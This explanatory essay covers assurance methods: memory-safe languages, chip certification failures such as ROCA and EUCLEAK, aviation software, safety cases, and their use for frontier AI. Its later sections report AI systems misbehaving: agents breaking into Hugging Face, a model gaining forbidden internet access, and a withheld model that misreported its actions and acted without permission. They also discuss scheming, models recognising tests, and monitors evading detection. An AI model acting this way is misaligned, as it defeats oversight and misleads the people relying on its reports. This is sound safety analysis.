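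A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The Llama model in Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing benchmark has over a thousand times as many. Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that people could study one behaviour of the ordinary model in readable form, but they call those results preliminary.

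## What field records show about design and certification

Researchers have tested CaMeL and similar designs mainly on benchmarks. Ordinary software has been in use for decades, so its records can show what happened after people relied on a design method or a certificate. But these records are harder to interpret than experiments, because nobody chose at random which products to build carefully. A company that adopts a demanding method may also have better programmers or simpler products. And outsiders learn only about faults that somebody found and reported.

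### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Programmers wrote most of today's operating systems in C and C++, which give a program almost free use of its own memory. If a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, the program may write past the space set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes take over the device by sending a carefully chosen message. Engineers call this and related mistakes memory-safety faults.

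In Rust, a newer language, the compiler rejects a program if it can't establish that every reference points to valid memory. The compiled program also checks, each time it uses a position in a list, that the position lies within the list. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. The unsafe blocks and the compiler are therefore the trusted base for a claim that a Rust program has no memory-safety faults.

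Since 2019 Google has favoured memory-safe languages for new code in Android, its operating system for phones, and has left most of the old code in place. The figures below are Google's own. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* and The Hacker News (2025) relay those for 2019 and 2024, Google published those for 2022 in a blog post that year, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, gives the latest:

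| Year | Memory-safety faults as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | under 50 |
| 2025 | under 20% | not given |

The number of memory vulnerabilities matters more than their share, which can fall just because other faults become more common. That number fell by over three-quarters in five years. If the shares and the numbers describe the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 158 in 2022. Perhaps researchers looked harder for other faults once the easy memory faults were gone, or there was more code to search. Either way, the new languages reduced memory faults without visibly reducing other kinds.

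Google didn't have to rewrite the old code, because the faults in it become rarer as people find and fix them. Most of the decline could come from no longer adding new faults.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

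The comparison between these two figures wasn't controlled. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its faults, although new code also tends to have more of them. The figure for C and C++ includes code from years when testing tools were worse. Developers may also have used the two languages for different parts of the system. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers only for its figures on reviewing and withdrawing code, not for fault density.

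Still, these differences would have to account for a factor of about a thousand. Better testing and different teams might plausibly account for a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of a hundred for the language. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because one fault in 5 million lines is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one per million. We also know how the language could have this effect, since its compiler rejects most such faults before anyone can run the program.

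About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C code, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Google found one, in an unsafe block of an image-decoding program. It never reached a public release, and Android's memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, would have turned an attack into a crash.

Google's developers also rolled back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes. These comparisons have better controls, though developers still chose which language to use for each job. If the figures hold elsewhere, this kind of assurance can save more work than it requires once programmers have learned the language.

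### What a Common Criteria evaluation covers

Governments that buy security products usually rely on an independent evaluation. The Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts, sets out how to do one. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited American laboratory, describes the process in *SoK*.

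The vendor writes a security target, a document that states what the product must do and which parts the evaluation covers. The vendor also chooses and pays a laboratory, which sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions. The laboratory's staff then run tests, search for vulnerabilities and record the evidence for each verdict, and a national authority reviews their work. An evaluator might find that a device offers nine encryption methods when the security target lists twelve, or that it accepts a security certificate it should reject.

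An evaluation usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate applies to one version in one configuration. It doesn't mean that the product has no vulnerabilities, and it doesn't cover functions outside the scope the vendor defined. Microsoft once obtained a certificate for Windows on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

Under many national schemes, products receive an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point out in *sec-certs* that the top levels, like class A1 of the Orange Book, require formal verification of the specification but not of the code. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, rates from 1 to 5 how thoroughly evaluators searched for vulnerabilities. Smart cards and other security chips often get the highest scores on this scale because they have to protect their secrets even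 from someone holding the chip.

### ROCA

Many smart cards use RSA keys for signing and encryption. To make a key, the chip picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can work out the primes from N can impersonate the card's owner. Infineon, a German chip maker, found primes with a shortcut called Fast Prime. Every prime it produced left a power of 65537 as its remainder when divided by the product of all the small primes up to about 700. The chip therefore didn't have to test numbers divisible by those small primes, but it had far fewer primes to choose from.

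Bernstein and Lange (2017) show in *Reconstructing ROCA* how visible the flaw was. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, so its powers leave only 1 or 10. The primes p and q therefore each leave 1 or 10, and so does their product N. A properly made N can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Division by 37 gives only 3 possible remainders instead of 36, division by 97 gives 6 instead of 96, and division by 331 gives 2 instead of 330. Only about one sound key in 158,000 would fit all four patterns by chance, so anyone who had tried these divisions on a handful of affected public keys would have noticed something wrong.

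Researchers at the CRoCS laboratory of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the flaw in January 2017 by statistically analyzing keys exported from cards, without needing to open a chip or see its code. According to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, an attacker with only the public key could recover a 1,024-bit private key for $40 to $80 of computing and a 2,048-bit one for $20,000 to $40,000. The team confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) put the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more. Estonia had 750,000 affected identity cards and blocked their keys in November 2017.

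By then the flaw had been in certified chips for about five years or more, including chips certified at level 5 and above. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates Fast Prime to 2000 and its first use to about ten years later, "after thorough reviews". Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the library containing Fast Prime, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. The chip's random number generator worked properly, so testing the generator alone would not have revealed the flaw.

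Bernstein and Lange found no sign that Infineon had ever let the public review the method. They ask whether BSI never requested a justification for it, or received a flawed one and missed the flaw. The public record doesn't show which. The discoverers also criticised the evaluation rules, which give a product extra points if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. A vendor therefore had a reason to keep the method secret from the people most likely to find the mistake. Bernstein and Lange worked out the attack within a week from a few published hints.

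Other manufacturers built products on the certified chip and obtained their own certificates. In conference slides, Janovsky traces the flaw from one BSI certificate to later German and French ones.

### EUCLEAK

Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found another weakness in Infineon's library. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, attacks a signature method called ECDSA, which many security keys use to log people in to websites. Each signature contains two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

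s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) modulo n

Here d is the secret key, k is a new random number for each signature, h comes from the message, and n is public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d.

To find k⁻¹, the chip used Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose length depends on the numbers involved. Infineon first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too small. Roche held a probe near the chip for a few minutes to record its electromagnetic signals, used them to time the divisions, and recovered the secret key after about a day of computing. The equipment cost about €10,000. An attacker also has to get hold of the device and open its case, so Roche advises people to keep using affected security keys, which still protect them against fraudulent websites.

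The weakness lasted about 14 years. In that time the chips went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, in which the laboratories could read the source code. Roche had neither the source code nor the design, and spent two years on the attack, with long breaks. He knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the ordinary version of Euclid's algorithm, and researchers had described that version as safe. Evaluators working from published attacks would probably have had none to try on it.

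The 80 evaluations that missed the weakness weren't independent. Eleven closely related chip models account for 41 of the certificates, and evaluators shared much the same training and literature. As with Salako and Zhao's correlated tests, the later passes may have added little evidence. If the evaluations had been independent, the formula for clean test runs would give 95% confidence that each had less than a 4% chance of finding the weakness.

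These two cases show that evaluations at the highest levels can miss serious faults for years, but not how often this happens. Vendors and laboratories don't publish the faults they repair during an evaluation, and researchers choose which chips to attack, with famous certified chips being attractive targets. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 current and archived certificates and matched them with public lists of vulnerabilities. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, but products with different requirements also differ in other ways that could explain this.

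Outsiders found both faults by examining finished chips, so the cases aren't evidence against auditing in general. The outsiders had different knowledge from the evaluators and could spend as long as they liked on one question. In a talk on the Estonian cards, Ansper (2017) concluded that certification doesn't show that a product is secure against known and unknown threats.

### Airborne software and DO-178C

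Airliner software has the best record of any widely used safety-critical software. Its main standard since 2011 has been DO-178C, which continues a series that began in the early 1980s. The standard sorts software by how much harm a failure could do. Most of the 71 objectives for the most critical level are about how developers write, review and test the software.

Developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. At the top level, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the mail assistant's guard pays when the payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit, the developer needs at least three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only the payee condition fails, and one where only the amount condition fails.

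Airlines make over 30 million flights a year, and accidents that investigators trace to a programming error are extremely rare. But the standard is not the only reason for this record, and its effect is hard to isolate because nobody flies a comparable fleet with software developed another way. Aircraft also have duplicate computers, backup systems and pilots, which can prevent many software faults from causing accidents. In 2005, for example, the pilots of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 recovered after its software used data from a sensor that had failed years earlier. The companies that make the software are also experienced, change it slowly, and learn from incident reports from airlines worldwide.

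Certified systems can still contain faults. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if it stayed switched on for 248 days, because a counter in its generator control units would overflow. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after about that long, the same kind of mistake as in the faulty version of the payment routine. Laboratory testing revealed the fault before it caused an accident.

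Other faults are in the requirements. On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, a faulty unit sent brief false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The flight control software had a filter for such readings, but the filter's designers hadn't foreseen two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The aircraft pitched down sharply, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators knew of no other such case in about 28 million flight hours on aircraft with this design, so no feasible amount of flight testing would have revealed the fault.

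The record does fit a more modest claim, that developers who follow the standard usually write code that matches its requirements. It also fits Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini's suggestion that the objectives justify a strong belief that the software is fault-free. But investigators study accidents and serious incidents, so they rarely learn of harmless coding errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

DO-178C applies once system engineers have decided what the software must do. Boeing's mistakes with the 737 MAX came before that point. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

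Boeing's safety argument assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a mistaken MCAS activation, as they would other faults in the tail's controls. Boeing therefore classed such an activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion, and no single fault may be able to cause it. The "major" classification allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

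Boeing checked its assumption with pilots in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests had simulated the movement of the tail but not the false sensor reading that would cause it. In a real failure, the reading would make the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. MCAS also activated again after the pilots corrected it. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

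In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a sensor gave false readings, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators traced them largely to the design of MCAS and the assumptions behind it, not to code that departed from its requirements. Maintenance and crew actions also contributed to the Lion Air crash. Regulators let the aircraft fly again after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rose too high.

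The two accidents show that this certification argument was unsound, but they are too few to show how often such arguments are wrong. A formal proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either accident. A more realistic simulator test might have, because the designers could have seen how pilots respond when several alarms go off at once. Certifiers also need to see how the parts of an argument fit together. A review by the FAA, NASA and regulators from nine other jurisdictions found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise.

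### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, tried to sell the kind of design assurance that the Anderson report had asked for. In 1981 its engineers began building a security kernel for the company's VAX computers, aiming at class A1 of the Orange Book. The kernel made one computer behave like several separate ones, each able to run an ordinary operating system at its own level of secrecy. Customers could therefore keep their existing programs.

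The engineers who built the VAX VMM Security Kernel wrote a formal specification and searched for covert channels. For example, two programs on separate virtual computers could signal to each other by speeding up or slowing down their use of a shared disk. The kernel made the clocks that programs could read slightly irregular, so that such signals were harder to time. *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1991) reports that the system was fast enough for the engineers to do much of its development on it.

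Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, before it went on sale. Steven Lipner, who managed the project, and his colleagues later gave mainly commercial reasons. Too few customers were ready to buy it, and US export controls would have restricted sales abroad. It also lacked features that buyers had come to expect, such as support for Ethernet networks. The assurance work made every addition slow, and the market changed while the engineers were working, as Neumann had warned.

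The kernel therefore has no record of resisting attackers in the field. Its cancellation is evidence about price and demand from only one company. Android's developers got a narrower guarantee, against one class of fault, but a compiler did most of the checking within seconds and they could keep adding features.

### Removing a class of fault or searching for its members

In hindsight, a fairly simple design rule would have excluded each of these faults:

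| Fault | Time in service before discovery | How people found it | A rule that would have excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | About 5 years or more | Statistics on exported keys | Choose almost evenly among all suitable primes |
| EUCLEAK | About 14 years | Measurements of a chip's signals | No calculation's timing may depend on a secret |
| Boeing 787 counter | About 3½ years | Laboratory test | No number may outgrow its storage |
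| MCAS | About 17 months | An accident | No single sensor may repeatedly push the nose down |

Cryptographers already knew the rule that timing should not depend on a secret, and an evaluator can apply it without knowing of any particular attack. An evaluator who checked Euclid's algorithm only against known attacks would find no problem until somebody invented one that worked, even though the timing had always depended on a secret, as Roche noticed in his early measurements. The rule covers only timing, however, and an attacker may also learn secrets from the strength of a chip's signals.

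Removing a class of faults works best when people can define the class without listing its members and a tool can enforce the definition. It has a greater advantage over searching for faults when there are many of them, because testers would have to find almost all of them to match it. To get from 1,000 faults per million lines to the 0.2 that Google estimates for Rust, testers would have to find 99.98% of them, and keep doing so as programmers add code. The advantage is greater still when there is an adversary, who needs only one fault that the testers missed.

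Searching for faults is better when nobody can write the rule beforehand. Boeing could have required two sensors, but no compiler can check whether a pilot will understand six alarms at once. Searching is also often better for old code, where people have already found many of the faults and a rewrite could introduce new ones. Google, for example, still tests Android's remaining C and C++ code and protects it while it runs.

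After designers remove a class of faults, the remaining faults are in the trusted base, such as Rust's unsafe blocks, or belong to other classes, such as a wrong requirement. People at least know where to look for faults in the trusted base. A search leaves the faults that the searchers didn't know how to recognise or didn't have time to reach, and these can be anywhere in the system. Teams with the same training may also miss the same faults, so the eightieth evaluation of Infineon's chips probably added little to the first.

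## Written safety arguments and AI developers' use of them

The owner of the mail assistant might now have a proof about the guard, test results for the model that reads the mail, and a red team's report. Each covers something different, and she still has to decide whether to connect the assistant to the bank. An assurance case is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that car makers, healthcare organisations and others have since adopted them.

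A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system. The argument explains why several narrower claims together establish it, and evidence supports the narrowest ones. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without showing that they are true. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock pointed out that some defeaters count against the claim itself, while others only undermine the evidence's support for it. For example, if a case claims that an AI assistant pays invoices correctly, a wrong payment counts against that claim. If the testers used invoices from only one supplier, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer give good reason to believe it.

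### A case for the mail assistant

Suppose the designer wants to claim that the assistant is safe enough to handle the company's invoices for a year. Nobody can test "safe enough", so she replaces it with three claims that are more precise:

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on | A defeater | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money goes to an account off the approved list | Proof about the guard's code; a review showing that only the guard can reach the bank | Design | An employee adds a fraudster to the list | Two people must approve each new account |
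| No more than $10,000 leaves in a day | Proof about the guard's running total; a test that cuts the power | Mostly design | The power fails after a payment but before the guard saves the total | The guard saves the new total before it pays |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary invoices leads to a wrong payment | 3,000 randomly sampled invoices, all handled correctly | Tests | The company changes its suppliers or the language model | She repeats the tests after any such change |

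The new order of steps in the second row deals with the power failure that could have defeated the payment routine. If the power now fails between the two steps, the saved total is too high, so the guard pays out less that day than it could have.

The first two claims hold for any message. The third holds only for ordinary mail, with 95% confidence, and gives no protection against a dishonest supplier who chooses what to send. But the daily limit applies to him too, so if the owner checks the bank statement once a week, he can take at most $70,000 before she has a chance to notice. She could not have worked out that maximum from the tests or the proof without the other facts in the case.

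Replacing "safe enough" with three precise claims is itself a step in the argument, and it assumes that no other harm matters. As with the payment routine's specification, a guard that held every invoice would satisfy all three claims, so a reviewer might ask for a fourth claim about late payments.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommend guards for AI systems, have developed stricter rules for assurance cases, called Assurance 2.0, which they first set out in a 2020 manifesto. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be too. An author may make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, calculate one figure from others, or turn a piece of evidence into a claim. She may also replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example by proving something about a mathematical model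 of the guard and applying it to the guard itself. Each step needs a side-claim stating when the step is valid. In the mail case, one side-claim would be that the three harms are the only ones that matter, so a reviewer would know where to look for the missing harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a red team finds nothing wrong with a system that was equally likely to be sound or faulty. If the team would miss a fault nine times in ten, the chance that the system is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%. If it would miss a fault once in ten times, the chance rises to about 91%. Auditing games can help estimate how often faults are missed. At the rates Egler and colleagues measured, for example, a pass from their agent, when given every tool, multiplies the odds that a fine-tuning job is harmless by only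 2.3.

Deductive steps also make it possible to add up doubts. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that in a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The designer of the mail assistant might judge her doubts as follows:

| What has to be true | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The proof about the guard is right | 0.5% |
| There is no other route to the bank | 2% |
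| Nobody can put a false account on the list | 3% |
| The sampled invoices resemble next year's | 5% |
| The error rate on such invoices is below 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| No other harm matters | 10% |

The doubts add up to 25.5%, so she can be at least 74.5% confident that the assistant is safe enough. She can be at least 94.5% confident in the claim about the approved list, which depends only on the first three rows. A perfect proof would reduce the total doubt by only half a percentage point, so she would do better to ask the bookkeeper what else could go wrong. The figures are judgements, and she can't copy the fifth one directly from the test's 95% confidence. She would have to combine the test result with a prior belief, for instance by conservative Bayesian inference.

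Assurance 2.0 aims for what philosophers call indefeasible justification. The people writing a case must search for defeaters until they judge that no credible new information would change the decision. They record each defeater with the answer to it, and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The result depends on who does the searching, because a team with a blind spot will record no defeaters there. Some 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips, for example, missed the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with reasoning and worked examples, but they haven't compared systems developed with and without it.

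### The Nimrod review

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The design had made this possible for many years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence, work that should have revealed this kind of danger.

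Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Its authors in effect looked for documents to support that assumption. BAE Systems left open about 40% of the hazards it had listed and left about 30% unclassified.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but an aircraft that will catch fire only if fuel escapes in the wrong place could easily have flown that long too. By the standard of Assurance 2.0, the record should have counted as only weak evidence against this hazard.

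Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shortened rather than abolished, and to be called "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave's review shows how badly a safety case can fail, but it can't show how often they fail because it covers a single accident.

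### Whether safety cases make systems safer

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She said engineers should instead try to find out how the system could cause an accident, and should do so early, while they can still change the design. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

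The evidence that assurance cases work is still limited. In 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined for NASA what it would mean for them to "work". They read more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and sorted the supposed benefits of assurance cases into seven groups. Most of the support for these benefits came from experience and expert opinion rather than experiments or accident rates.

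An experiment to test whether safety cases prevent accidents would need thousands of systems. Suppose 1 system in 100 has a serious accident within ten years, and a safety case would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 systems with safety cases and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Historical comparisons are easier to make, but their results are harder to interpret. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Any later improvement could have come from either change.

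In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues read safety arguments from real projects and found several kinds of fallacy in them. Researchers could test whether reviewers notice such flaws by planting a false assumption in a safety case and counting how many reviewers find it, as in an auditing game.

Against Leveson, Rushby argues that a written argument gives reviewers something specific to criticize. Assurance 2.0 tries to counter the bias she describes by requiring writers to search for defeaters, or reasons their argument might be wrong. Michael Holloway of NASA has reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, which suggests that an industry without explicit assurance cases still relies on an implicit one. Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case begins with the system's development and rests on a search for hazards, which is much of what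 Leveson asks for.

But these replies mostly describe good safety cases, whereas Leveson worries about what companies produce when they need approval. A regulator can require a document more easily than an honest search for problems. A single written argument might have helped the regulators who received information about the 737 MAX in fragments, but Boeing did have an argument about MCAS, and its reviewers accepted the assumption it made about pilots. Leveson is right about the evidence, and for now the best reason to write a safety case is that it makes assumptions easier to find.

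For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about trusting generative AI in software work. They found that organisations establish trust in four ways, which they call operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. They also suggest that trouble arises when the authority an organisation gives to AI doesn't match the organisation's ability to support it. For example, a national ministry reported that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies.

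One of the 18 interviewees, an architect of driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, so his company must rely on other evidence too. The interviews show how experienced people think about trust, but not whether their methods work, because Bosch and colleagues didn't measure how the systems performed. They chose interviewees for the variety of their experience, partly through their own contacts. They offer their idea about authority as a hypothesis for others to test.

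### Four arguments about AI models

Researchers began to apply safety cases to frontier models in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. Earlier that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues had described four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. Evidence from later experiments shows where each is weak:

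| Argument | What the developer claims | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Testers may fail to bring out an ability, and the next model may have it |
| Control | Safeguards around the model would prevent a catastrophe | A guard needs a way to recognise a harmful action |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | Auditors miss many hidden faults, and models may recognise tests |
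| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | AI models tend to make the same mistakes as one another |

The first attempts to write out such arguments were openly incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of parts of a possible safety case, and said that they were entirely preliminary and did not commit the company to anything. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and several other organisations produced a sketch about scheming, in which a model pursues its real aims while hiding them from its developers. Their summary, *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, warned that the sketch lacked details crucial to a strong case.

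Feakins and colleagues compared this work with established practice in March 2026. They object mainly that most of it starts too late. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and many later cases amount to the argument that a model is safe because its developer looked for problems and didn't find any. A safety engineer would instead follow a system from its first design until its retirement. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its makers made throughout its development, and that testing it by firing birds into it is only one step among many.

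They say the late start leaves out things a developer could consider before training, such as the risks of a new architecture whose reasoning is harder to read, or changes that would limit a model's knowledge of weapons. They also disagree with other researchers' suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable models. They suspect these arguments matter more for more capable models, because more depends on the people who run them.

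Some AI safety cases also leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found one that cited test results as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why such tests would justify it. A safety case for the mail assistant would have the same gap if it only listed 3,000 correct payments to support the claim that no fraud is possible.

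The problem is harder for AI than for engines. An engineer can explain how the shape of a fan blade helps it survive a bird strike, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a particular training method makes a model honest. A developer that records every decision, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, may still not know how those decisions affected the model. Feakins and colleagues also base much of their confidence in safety cases on long use in other industries, where there is little evidence of benefit.

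Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers should use the safety case to collect that evidence from the beginning. They recognise in his objection a danger their field calls "paper safety", meaning a document that only confirms a decision already made. The Nimrod's safety case was such a document.

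### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI had strong reasons to pay attention to what happens before deployment. In July 2026, during a test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it halted training of its most capable models after one of them briefly gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for a safety case that would cover training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in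 aviation or nuclear power.

The technical part covers the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how people and AI agents would check training tasks for ways to score well by cheating, and adjust the scoring to penalise models that try. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. The training run would pause automatically if no one responded in time to an urgent alert from the monitors.

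Another recommendation is not to show automated graders the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. If training rewarded or punished this text, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer reveals what the model is doing. Like Wheeler's repeatable compiler, this design decision keeps a later audit possible.

The operational part of OpenAI's training safety guidelines resembles Assurance 2.0. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second staff member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the training run alone. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security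 weakness, a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause in the training, for instance by removing one part and seeing whether the behaviour still appears. OpenAI says developers should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the conclusions.

These are OpenAI's own descriptions of practices it was still introducing. The Indian Express notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of models inside or outside the company, which is the opposite of the gap that Feakins and colleagues criticised. The practices also need an argument connecting them. For example, a monitor that catches "most" misbehaviour supports a claim about harm only if the team can state what share it catches, how they measured it, and why a model that recognises tests wouldn't inflate the measured share.

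In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks full use of the guidelines would be far better than current practice. But he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. Those attempts would be useful evidence because they show how often only the outer safeguards prevent harm.

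### A model withheld after testing

On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

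This is a clear success for auditing. OpenAI assessed a finished model before any customer could rely on it and found faults that its training hadn't prevented. No argument based on the training method could have established beforehand whether the model would report its actions honestly. The testers could also compare the model with its predecessor, which Treutlein and colleagues' auditing agent didn't do.

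The account comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't show what else the tests would have missed. One withheld model also can't establish a detection rate, since outsiders don't know how many models with similar faults passed. OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same underlying model, but a pass would be less convincing after repeated attempts. If the tests miss a certain kind of deception one time in five, and a developer makes five deceptive versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. To avoid this, the developer has to find out why the first version failed, not just train until the tests stop detecting the deception.

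### From training to deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a process that covers more of a model's life, with separate stages for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to escape their isolated environment to test whether the containment works.

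As more people use a model, the safety argument has to depend more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product. Evidence that is good enough at one stage may therefore be too weak at the next. Assessing the argument at each stage is closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend than making a single decision at release.

OpenAI says that it uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. A model that hides its intentions when it reasons might deceive the monitor and do well in alignment tests, so both layers could fail for the same reason. OpenAI says it measures how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which would help estimate this risk. According to the post, an internal advisory group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the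 OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies report to the organisation whose models they judge.

### Outside assessors

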